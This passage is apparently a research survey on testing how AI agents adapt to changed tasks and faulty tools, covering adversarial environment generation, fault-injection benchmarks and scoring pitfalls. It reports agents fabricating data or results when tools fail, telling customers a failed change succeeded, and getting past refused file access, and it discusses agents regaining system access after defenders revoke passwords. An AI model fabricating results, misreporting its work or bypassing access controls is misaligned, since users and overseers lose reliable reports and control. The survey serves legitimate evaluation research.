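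Judging by Astra's logs, an agent can sometimes adapt to a problem without diagnosing it. Astra named the missing physics in only 66% of runs, but in the runs where it didn't, its ranges were still right 82% of the time. It often designed experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the faulty simulator happened to be accurate. A tester who gave credit only for a correct explanation would have underrated it. However, Weston and colleagues studied a single laboratory problem in which the simulator was wrong from the start, so their results don't show how Astra would cope with a rule that changed after it had learned the old one.

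### Can a tester know that a change is new to the model?

A model's training cutoff is weak evidence that it hasn't seen a particular paper. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) found that developers had published a cutoff for only 10 of 20 current models. The SDPO paper appeared in January, before the 16 February 2026 cutoff listed for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the dates alone don't rule out that Sol had seen it. The models' behaviour is better evidence. Owen and Bye report signs of memorised details in the newer models and contrast them with Sol and Fable 5, but a model can know something without revealing it. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) tries to infer undisclosed training dates by quizzing models, and warns that all its results are estimates. Even with an exact date, a tester wouldn't know which documents the developer used.

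Testers can instead write tasks for which the training data is little help. Weston and colleagues generated their final tasks from fresh random seeds and froze them before running any model on them. Each task is therefore new, but the hidden flaws are classic pitfalls of the method, which may well appear in a model's training data. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) goes further by using invented rules that contradict common sense. In one of its games, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch instead of working hard. Training data about offices will probably mislead a model here. Such games are less realistic, however, so an agent that does badly in an absurd office might still handle a new date format perfectly well.

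Practice on changed tasks also makes it harder to tell how adaptable a model is. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary terminal tasks, and it solved 11% of the changed tasks in their test. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of other tasks, it solved 28%, and its score on unchanged tasks barely fell. The test tasks were new to the model both times, but the second time it had practised on changes made by the same generator as those in the test. It may have become more adaptable, or it may have learned what that generator tends to break. On a second set of tasks, its success rate rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%, which is too small a gain to show which explanation is right.

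A tester can therefore show that a particular task is new, and sometimes that its rule contradicts what a model would expect, but can rarely show that the kind of change is new. This matters little when testing whether an agent can get back into a system after a defender revokes its password, because experience with revoked passwords is part of that ability. But to support a claim about obstacles that nobody anticipated, the tester would have to withhold whole kinds of change from developers, for example by letting them practise on broken permissions and then testing their agents on false data, and report the results for each kind separately.

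## Can environments be generated to find where an agent fails to adapt?

Software can search for situations that defeat a particular agent, and language models now write many of those situations. This search is a good way to find obstacles that the agent can't get past, but a poor way to estimate how often it will fail or to rank it against other agents, unless testers correct for the search.

### Each test depends on the last

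Testers who plant novelty by hand usually choose their changes before the agent starts. In an adaptive test, the next environment depends on how the agent did in the last one. Each round has five steps:

1. Propose an environment, such as the records job with a date format that changes halfway.
2. Check that an agent could succeed in it, for example by writing a solution and running it.
3. Run the agent, preferably several times, because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time.
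4. Score the failure. A score that records near misses, such as the share of dates filed wrongly, guides the search better than pass or fail.
5. Alter the environment and return to step 2. If the agent coped with the rejected December date, the next version might accept every date and misfile some of them without an error.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a test in which agents follow written directions to a room or object. A language model rewrites the directions based on the agent's score, making small changes if the agent nearly failed on the last version and larger ones if it coped easily.

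The second step matters because the easiest way to make an agent fail is to give it an impossible task.

### Likely failures in aircraft and cars

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of search on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A second program controlled the chance events in a flight simulator. It learned by trial and error to cause a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

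An unlucky enough series of events can make almost any system fail. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for you to react. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely path to a failure, using this reward:

- during the simulation: the logarithm of the probability of each chosen event
- at the end, if a failure occurred: a fixed bonus
- at the end, if no failure occurred: minus the distance by which the planes missed

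The miss distance guides the search towards failures. Once it has found one, the logarithms guide it towards more likely ones, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Three independent events that each have a 1 in 10 chance happen together 1 time in 1,000, so the search scores them higher than a single event with a 1 in 10,000 chance. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to simulated driving.

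Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, and searched for cases in which only ACAS X failed. This also excludes collisions that nothing could prevent, since both systems would fail in those.

### POET and PAIRED

Researchers who train agents also needed environments that were hard but possible. Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and paired each course with its own agent. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) explains that POET mutates only courses whose agent scores above a minimum. POET trains each agent on its own course and replaces it if an agent from another course does better there. POET solved many courses that direct training could not, so an agent's failure on a course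 is weak evidence that the course is impossible.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, which compares two agents instead of setting a minimum score. A generator builds an environment, both agents attempt it, and the generator's reward is the tested agent's regret:

regret = second agent's return − tested agent's return, in the same environment

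An agent's return is its total reward. Suppose that agents earn up to 1 point for reaching a goal quickly and nothing for failing to reach it:

| Environment | Second agent's return | Tested agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Maze with one long detour | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Room with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimised the tested agent's return would choose the walled-off goal, while one that maximises regret chooses the maze, because an impossible environment gives both agents the same return and so regret is zero. Dennis and colleagues observed this difference in practice. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a human-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a generator that minimised their return. This is evidence that PAIRED produces useful training environments, but the experiment did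 not test how well it diagnoses an agent's weaknesses.

A search for high regret misses environments that are solvable but defeat both agents, because their regret is also zero. Luck can also mislead the search, because Dennis and colleagues compared the second agent's best attempt with the tested agent's average. In a game decided by a coin toss, two identical agents would usually show a regret of about half a point. The generator can also favour the second agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which PAIRED's generator could apply forces to the agents, and it appeared to tell them apart and push the tested agent harder.

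*SPADE* (2026) runs the same agent with and without a hint, instead of using a second agent, and takes the difference in score as the regret. An agent that succeeds only with the hint has a weakness worth studying. If it fails even with the hint, the environment may be impossible, or the hint may not have helped enough.

### Language models as test writers

Language models can write whole environments cheaply, but many of them don't work at first. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports a cost of about $4.12 per environment. In that paper, 60% of the environment ideas a model wrote alone led to environments that passed every check, compared with 80% of the ideas people reviewed and edited. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports that one round of automatic repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) starts from sequences of tool calls and writes a user request and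 database records to fit each sequence. To check that the task is solvable, it gives an agent the correct tool calls in a shuffled order with the details hidden.

In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine models write ten text games each, with a hint for every game. The aim was a game that capable players would lose without the hint and win with it. Every model played all 90 games, with up to 24 actions per attempt. Each model then revised its own games once after seeing how other models had played, and every model played the new versions.

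Without the hint, the revisions cut the average success rate from 84.9% to 78.5%. With the hint, it stayed at about 92%, so the revised games were harder but not impossible. However, the instructions for revising the games called for traps, not rules that change midway. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents handle an unfamiliar situation than of how they abandon a plan that used to work.

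Jin and colleagues checked whether each game was solvable by running its code, having its author review it in a fresh session, and auditing any version that all nine models lost, with or without the hint. The audit covered 3 of 360 versions. Two models found winning moves for all three, yet both models and a manual review judged the games invalid. One game, for example, revealed its delivery deadlines only after the delivery. A winning sequence therefore doesn't prove that a player could have known how to win. This audit would have missed an equally unfair game if one model had won it by luck.

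Singh and colleagues start from how an agent succeeded instead of how it failed. Their software breaks a condition that GPT-5.5's solution relied on. They kept a changed task only if GPT-5.5 solved it in at least one of eight new attempts and no attempt involved cheating. One task was to count error messages in log files. The software had saved the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing and gave no error. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the files, spotted the encoding and counted correctly. In another, GPT-5.5 identified the zero counts as suspicious but repeated the search and reported them anyway.

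### Why hard cases don't give a failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A search samples difficult cases far more often than they occur, and it may keep returning to the same case.

Suppose that the date format stays the same in 95% of real records jobs, changes with an error message in 4% and changes silently in 1%. A search concentrates on the silent changes:

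| Date format | Share of real jobs | Test runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Change with an error | 4% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Silent change | 1% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The agent failed 86 of its 200 test runs, or 43%. To estimate how often it would fail in real use, the tester weights each failure rate by how common that kind of job is:

0.95 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% + 0.01 × 80% = 3.1%

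Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual runs, weighting each by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. The real probabilities are hard to know, and the estimate depends on them. If silent changes made up 3% of jobs and unchanged formats 93%, the estimate would rise to about 4.7%. Weighting also can't account for obstacles that the search never tried.

The uncorrected failure rate makes a dangerous autonomous agent look easier to stop than it is. An agent that fails 43% of its tests would still get through about 97% of ordinary jobs. But ordinary frequencies don't apply when defenders choose the obstacles, and defenders could use the same search to look for obstacles that reliably stop an agent.

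Testers would have to retest any environment where a search found that an agent fails, because some of those failures would be due to chance. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time in each of 1,000 environments and is run three times in each, it will fail all three runs in about eight of them by chance. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) guard against this by freezing what a search finds and testing it on separate tasks. In one study, they compared three ways of organising an agent's work. Adding a planning step and a checker raised success by 3.75 percentage points on the 40 tasks used for the search, but made no difference on 40 other tasks. With so few tasks, a small real benefit remains possible.

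### Comparing agents fairly

Environments fitted to one agent's weaknesses don't rank other agents fairly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to select hard questions for language models, and the rankings could change a lot depending on which model selected them. In smaller experiments with questions people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately. Difficulty alone may not be the problem, since *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that deliberately difficult texts ranked models better than randomly chosen texts did.

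A model that writes a test may also have an advantage on it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) measures this advantage by comparing a model's ranking on its own test with its average ranking on tests written by other models.

One remedy is to freeze a set of environments and run every agent on it, as Singh and colleagues did. The changes were relevant to all seven models, which used the altered part of the system in more than 90% of runs. But freezing a set does not remove the bias in how testers chose it. On the first set of tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% and Kimi-2.6 scored 92.7% before the changes, but afterwards they scored 74.5% and 74.7%. GPT-5.5 may have lost its lead because the changes targeted its solutions, although it stayed well ahead on the other two sets.

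Testing every agent on every other agent's hard cases spreads the bias more evenly. In Jin and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Sol did better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash across all 90 games. But it won only 75% of its attempts at DeepSeek's games, while DeepSeek won 92% of its attempts at GPT-5.6-Sol's, because DeepSeek had written harder games. Comparing the two agents only on each other's games could therefore have ranked them wrongly. Full cross-testing is expensive because doubling the number of agents also doubles the number of environments, which quadruples the runs. Jin and colleagues spent about $5,400 on their models, 85% of it on playing the games.

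### Do generated obstacles share their author's blind spots?

Different game authors probably share some of the same ideas. Eight of the nine game authors in Jin and colleagues' study wrote games whose outcome depended on whether a number was odd or even, without being asked to. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 each wrote a game about a faulty cooling system in which several instruments shared a hidden error. An agent trained on games like these could do well on the test and still be unprepared for obstacles that none of the game authors thought of.

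Singh and colleagues rely less on imagination by starting from what an agent did, but GPT-5.5 can still break only the assumptions it has identified. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, which is weak evidence of realism because the same model wrote them. Comparing the changes with obstacles that agents had met in real work would be more convincing.

The solvability check can also cause a second problem. Singh and colleagues keep only tasks that GPT-5.5 can solve, so their test may be too easy to show where a much stronger agent fails. *COvolve* (2026) avoids this limit by building the solution into the environment. Its mazes keep a clear route to the goal and place the keys and doors in a workable order, so they are solvable even if no current agent can solve them. A solution is harder to guarantee in realistic software, where the author may not foresee every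 effect of a change.

Using several models to write the games also helps, and the strongest players don't necessarily write the best games. Claude Opus 5 was one of the two strongest players in Jin and colleagues' study, but it lost at least once in ten of the games. Three smaller models wrote nine of those ten.

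## How well do agents recover when their tools fail?

Agents usually recover when a tool returns an error once and then works again. They recover much less often when the tool stays broken, and least often when it returns a wrong answer that looks right. Several studies from 2026 found that wrong answers are harder to handle than error messages. The scores are less settled because they depend heavily on what the tester tells the agent beforehand, how the error reaches the model, and what the tester counts as recovery.

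### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection breaks only one part of a working system, so a tester can see what that fault does, whereas a search for hard environments can change everything about a task at once. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, gives the usual reason for causing faults deliberately, which is that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

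Chaos engineering applies the idea to services that are already running. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own systems. One of them, Chaos Monkey, randomly shuts down servers to check that the system starts replacements by itself. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains that engineers first state what the system should withstand, then inject the fault and watch what happens.

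ReliabilityBench applied this method to agents in January 2026, using adjustable mixes of faults like those in live services. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) points out that chaos tools test whether a system withstands a fault, while a test of an agent scores how the agent responds to it.

An agent is harder to test than a server because it chooses its own actions and may never use the tool the tester has broken. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached two kinds of fault to tools that the correct solution required, but the faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. An agent's failures can also be harder to notice, because a failing server usually stops responding, whereas an agent can turn bad data into a fluent, confident report.

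### Explicit and silent, temporary and permanent

ToolMaze separates explicit from silent faults and temporary from permanent ones. Adding intermittent faults, which come and go, gives six combinations, and the records job could produce them all:

| | Explicit (an error message) | Silent (a plausible wrong result) |
|---|---|---|
| Transient: clears by itself | The new service is busy, but accepts the same record a second later | A read returns the wrong customer once, then the right one |
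| Intermittent: comes and goes | The service rejects records in bursts whenever it is overloaded | Some reads return an old copy of the record |
| Permanent: lasts until somebody fixes it | The service rejects 25/12/2024 every time | The service files 3 April as 4 March every time |

If a fault is permanent, the agent should change its request, try a different tool or report honestly that it can't do the job. Intermittent faults are tricky to handle because one successful call doesn't show that the problem has gone. A tool that never replies is hard to classify because the agent gets neither an answer nor an error message.

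Silent faults also vary in how easy they are to detect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, corrupted numbers are off by 20% to 60%. An agent may be unable to spot such an error without a second source, whereas a negative stock count is obviously wrong.

### ToolMaze: every way round, listed in advance

A tester who breaks a tool needs to know whether the agent could still have finished. Zhu and colleagues solved this in ToolMaze, released in June 2026, by working out the solutions before writing the tasks:

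1. A language model picks from 270 simulated tools, such as a weather lookup or a flight booking, and arranges the calls in a graph. An arrow from one call to another means that the second uses the first one's output.
2. Software lists every valid route through the graph, including routes that use substitute tools, and marks the shortest.
3. A language model writes a user request to fit the graph. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and Zhu and colleagues keep the task only if the two graphs match.

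Each of the four levels has 100 tasks. Tasks at the first level follow a single chain of tool calls with no substitutes. At the second level, one tool can replace another tool or a short series of steps. At the third, whole sequences of tools can replace each other. The fourth combines several such choices. The average number of valid routes rises from one at the first level to six at the fourth.

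Agents attempt every task once without a fault and once with each of four types of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent, for a total of 2,000 cases. Where several tools could do the same step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so an agent can't avoid it by happening to choose a different tool. An explicit fault might be "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Tool Permanently Removed". Silent faults include values that break physical laws, values that contradict each other and missing required fields, so most of them contain some sign that something is wrong.

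Alongside the recovery rate, Zhu and colleagues calculate a success rate and a recovery cost:

task success rate = successful runs ÷ all runs

recovery cost of a successful run = 1 − (fewest calls needed after the fault ÷ calls the agent made after the fault)

An agent that takes the shortest route around the fault has a cost of 0, and one that fails after meeting the fault has a cost of 1. If the shortest route takes 4 calls and the agent uses 10, the cost is 0.6. The benchmark averages the cost over all runs, counting those that never met the fault as 0. This makes a weak agent look better than it is, because a run that fails before reaching the fault gets the same score as a perfect recovery. It would be fairer to average only over runs that met the fault, as the recovery rate does.

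Zhu and colleagues tested nine models. With instructions that warned of possible failures, the average recovery rates were:

| | Explicit fault | Silent fault | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 points |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 points |
| Average | 59.8% | 22.6% | 37.1 points |

The rate fell by 37 percentage points, more than half of its original value, and not by around 37% as stated in the paper's summary. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, mainly because agents already did badly when those faults were explicit.

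Agents recovered best at the second level, where a ready substitute exists. They did worse on the single chains, where the only right response to a permanent fault is to stop, and worse again as the graphs grew more complicated.

### Is an announced fault still unanticipated?

Zhu and colleagues ran each model with two sets of instructions. The unwarned set asks for every part of the task and doesn't mention failures. The warned set adds four things: tools may fail or return unexpected data, the agent should consider whether each result is coherent and usable, different combinations of tools may do the same job, and the agent should stop and report the problem if nothing works. With the warning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average task success under faults of the nine models:

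| Fault | Unwarned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Explicit, permanent | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, transient | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 9.0% | 34.0% |
| Average | 26.4% | 46.3% |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since no model's score on tasks without faults changed by more than 3.5 points between the two sets of runs. Most of Gemini's gain came on the silent faults. It could often deal with a false result once it had a reason to check for one, so its main problem without the warning was that it tended not to check.

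The warning covers tool failures in general and how to handle them, but not which failure will occur or at which step. In the records job, this would be like telling the agent that the new service sometimes changes its rules, without saying which rule or when. The agent still doesn't know the specific fault in advance, but it no longer has to realise unaided that something might be wrong. The unwarned score is therefore the better measure of how well agents adapt to unanticipated obstacles.

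The score agents get when warned matters more for some questions about danger, because anyone who wants an agent to persist can easily paste a similar warning into its instructions. An evaluator who reported only Gemini's unwarned score of 26.4% would understate what a determined user could get from the model.

The warning also tells agents that they may stop, which reveals part of how they are scored. ToolMaze counts stopping as success when no route remains, but the instructions without the warning require every part of the task and never mention stopping. The permission to stop may explain some of the gain on permanent faults, but it can't explain the gain on silent transient faults, where the right response is to call the tool again.

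### Faults taken from real bug reports

ToolMaze gives its four kinds of fault equal weight, which is convenient but arbitrary. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its mix of faults on reported problems. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to call tools that run on separate servers. The researchers gathered discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o sorted the threads by the kind of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers who independently labelled a sample of 117 threads mostly agreed with each other.

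Most of the threads did not describe a failure, so the breakdown covers only the 13,824 that did. Of these failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent and 0.75% were transient. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results and 10% were delays or missing replies.

These shares count only the faults people report, and few people file a bug report about an outage that lasted two seconds. Iannillo and colleagues recognise this bias and treat their mix as a stress test. The mix of faults can change a headline score a great deal. ToolMaze's average recovery rate for explicit faults is about 60% when half of them are permanent. If 91% were permanent, the same agents would average about 42%.

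MCP-Injector is software that sits between an agent and its tools and can alter, delay or block the tools' replies. The experiment ran each of 25 tasks three times with every combination of two models, three scaffolds and three conditions (no injector, an injector that passed everything through unchanged, and an injector that caused faults), for a total of 1,350 runs. The pass-through condition checked that the injector did no harm when it caused no faults.

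When MCP-Injector caused faults, the average task-completion score given by a judge model fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, counting unfinished runs as zero. Between 88% and 97% of faulted runs still finished, depending on the model and scaffold, but with much worse results on average. A company that monitored only whether its agents finished would therefore notice little of the decline.

However, the score is hard to interpret as a measure of adaptability because it does not separate faults that an agent could have worked around from faults that left no way to finish. In 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, the agent met no fault at all. When these runs are excluded, the score falls by 67% rather than 60%. One agent did unit conversions from memory instead of using the tool it was supposed to use, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

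The three scaffolds were LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and a plan-and-execute loop from an existing benchmark. Agents lost the least with LangChain, but the differences were borderline significant. The plan-and-execute loop made more tool calls, so it averaged 8.6 faults per run, compared with about 2 for the others.

### Do larger models recover better?

Zhu and colleagues fitted a trend to six open models. On that trend, ordinary success rose by 17.85 points with each tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while recovery rose by only 4.88 points. From the ratio of these gains, they found that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with size than ordinary success does.

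That ratio is less reliable than it looks because the six models come from four developers, so the effect of size is mixed with the effects of other differences between them. Two models from one developer, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B, succeeded on 42.3% and 42.0% of tasks without faults, although the second is almost 15 times larger. A trend line through the six models is weak evidence of what would happen if one developer only made its model bigger.

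The individual scores are better evidence that recovery differs from ordinary success. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate of the nine models, at 77%. With faults and no warning, it averaged 21.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Iannillo and colleagues make a stronger claim in their subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". They measured what share of its fault-free score each of two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, kept under faults. The estimated difference was almost zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the larger model might keep a much bigger or much smaller share than the smaller one.

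The two models were also about equally good without faults, scoring 8.37 and 8.13 on the runs they finished. The experiment therefore can't show that recovery lags behind ability, because the larger model was hardly more capable on these tasks. The larger model's longer outputs may also have put it at a disadvantage, since both models had the same small limit on how much text they could process at once. Under faults, it finished fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), but its finished answers scored higher.

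Comparing two models from one family can show that a larger model is not always more robust, but it can't establish a trend. It is even weaker evidence about the leading closed models, which are far more capable than either.

### Which faults do the most harm?

AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool described in an August 2026 paper, corrupts the model's own replies on their way to the scaffold, as if the connection to the model's provider were unreliable. Its developers tested 65 fault settings on five agent systems and four models.

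Of the six basic kinds of fault, cutting replies off at 30% of their length did the most damage. Server errors and timeouts did less because ordinary software detects a crash and tries again, while a shortened reply can pass for a complete one and affect later steps. People and programs looking for the cause correctly identified shortened replies only 4.3% of the time.

MapCoder, which writes code through a fixed sequence of model calls, had the largest losses, at 46 to 49 percentage points on one coding test with every model. It ranked last with all four models, but the order of the other systems changed, although the project's page says that the ranking stays the same. In the page's own table, EvoMAC lost the least of four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. The one system that the page lists as a single agent with tools lost less than one point, though on a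 different benchmark. These results mostly reflect how a pipeline handles a bad reply, and only partly an agent's ability to change its plan.

*AgentCheck* (2026) supports ToolMaze's findings on faults in the tools themselves. Five agent configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but fewer than 5 out of 10 when it returned bad data.

### Reporting an answer that the agent never had

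An agent that can't get the data may say so, or it may give an answer anyway. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often each happens. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, and each task had a designed alternative route. The researchers sorted the results of 2,100 runs into correct answers, fabrications (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) and honest failures:

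| | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Fabricated | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Honest failure | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4. Recovery rates alone don't show this difference, which may matter more to users than the small difference in recovery.

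The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. When the system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78.1% in an honest report. To check that the tool's output caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that output and kept the fault at the same point in the task. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and a refusal in 16.0%.

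Some of the cases counted as fabrication are better described as failures to notice missing data. In one, the agent received only half of the rows, added them correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Its mistake was assuming that the data were complete. Adding an instruction never to fabricate a value cut the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not reduce it when the data were partial. An agent that believes its data are complete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

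Kaynar and colleagues also found that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs where they repeated a failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% of runs where they repeated it once or not at all. This is some evidence against the idea that agents make things up after many failed attempts, but it doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication. The second group includes many runs with partial data, which had no error to retry. Where the system refused access, agents fabricated at about the same rate however often they retried.

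Letting the model reason in writing before acting seemed to reduce fabrication. Without that reasoning, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, though the agents were correct just as often.

### Did the agent ignore the evidence?

When an agent passes on a false value, a tester may conclude that it ignored evidence to the contrary. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, argue that this follows only if the evidence reached the agent before it used the value. They planted faults in simulated airline and retail customer service, ran five models 1,191 times, and worked out when each of three things happened:

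- the false value reached the agent
- the agent had received enough information to contradict it
- the agent first used the affected fact, in a message or a tool call

An agent has ignored evidence if it relied on the false value and the second event came before the third.

For example, a customer asks to change a flight, and the tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then checks the reservation. Another checks first, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. Both messages are false, but only the second agent had evidence of the failure before sending its message.

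In the main analysis of this fault, agents accepted the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 57 of those 101 runs, they never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 they saw it only after they had relied on the false report. They saw it in time in the remaining 17, which are the only runs where a tester could show that they ignored evidence.

The other 84 runs are still failures because He and colleagues had confirmed, for every case, that an ordinary tool call could reveal the truth before the agent used the false value. Failing to check is a different problem from seeing the truth and not revising the plan, and it needs a different remedy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in 30 runs and accepted the false report every time. GPT-5.6-Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report once.

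Small details of the interface affected how often agents checked. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs instead of 61, and accepted the false report in all 115 instead of 76. Like the warning in ToolMaze, this suggests that many failures come from agents not checking.

Two other faults reflect worse on the agents, because the evidence against the false value arrived with it. In one, the tool gave a return flight date that was too early, and the outbound flight's date in the same record showed that it couldn't be right. Agents accepted the false date in all 149 runs. In the other, the tool gave the wrong payment type alongside an identifier that pointed to the right one, and agents accepted the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

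SSCBench also shows why "recovered" is ambiguous. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late, it no longer stood by the false report at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where it saw the reservation in time, it still stood by the false report at the end. A tester who read only the end of each conversation would credit the 26 with recovering, although each had already acted on a falsehood. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising it later and repairing its effects.

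Sorting runs this finely is difficult to automate. A judge model that knew the details of the planted fault still flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on it. Kaynar and colleagues also found that two judge models agreed on only 67% of runs when naming the type of behaviour, but on 94% when comparing the final answer with the truth. Judge models can therefore be trusted more to grade whether an agent succeeded than to explain why it failed.

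### The same error in a different place

A failure may also come from how the scaffold presents an error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the text of each error the same but changing where it appeared in the conversation.

Scaffolds normally return an error as the result of the tool call. When the error was temporary, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

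But with the failed call removed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after only 2% of permanent errors, compared with 95% in the normal format. It stopped every time when the scaffold kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message. In this comparison the note also included a sentence of advice, such as to tell the user what had happened, so these figures show how well the model followed advice in each format, not whether it could have worked out what to do alone.

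With that last format, success on ToolMaze's explicit faults rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those of 32 to 70 billion. The format made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Stronger models may be less sensitive to it, but testers can't assume so. If moving the error message might raise a model's recovery rate, a low rate is weak evidence that the model can't recover. Two models' rates are comparable only if both models receive errors in the same way.

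The format also affected how often an agent made up data outright. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, it wrote a results file anyway in 5 of 12 runs, necessarily with made-up contents. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

### When retrying does damage

ToolMaze treats a retry as the right response to a transient fault, and in a simulation retrying is harmless. In real work it can do harm, because the first attempt may have succeeded. Suppose the agent in the records job sends 100 records and the connection drops before the reply arrives. Sending them again may duplicate those customers in the new database, but assuming they arrived may leave 100 customers missing.

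Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the software around an agent by crashing it in the middle of an action or sending the same action twice, 200 times in all. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, for example because the receiving system recognises the second request as a copy. Three simple designs each repeated the action's effect in 117 cases. A design that kept a permanent log of actions, protected against duplicates and checked the receiving system after a crash repeated it in none.

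Without that final check, the software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where it crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full design completed actions at about one-seventh the rate of the simplest one.

Xu recorded the models' replies in advance and reused them, so the experiment tests the software and not any model's judgement. The result still matters for scoring agents, because a run that ends with two copies of every record is not a success. A benchmark that counts a successful retry as a recovery should therefore also inspect the receiving system.

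### When getting past the obstacle is the wrong answer

Testers disagree about what an agent should do when a system refuses it access. Woo and colleagues count it as correct to stop and tell the user. In ToolMaze, an agent that receives "Access Forbidden" should use another tool if one would work. Kaynar and colleagues accept any route to the right answer, and in one experiment they also let agents change the file's permissions.

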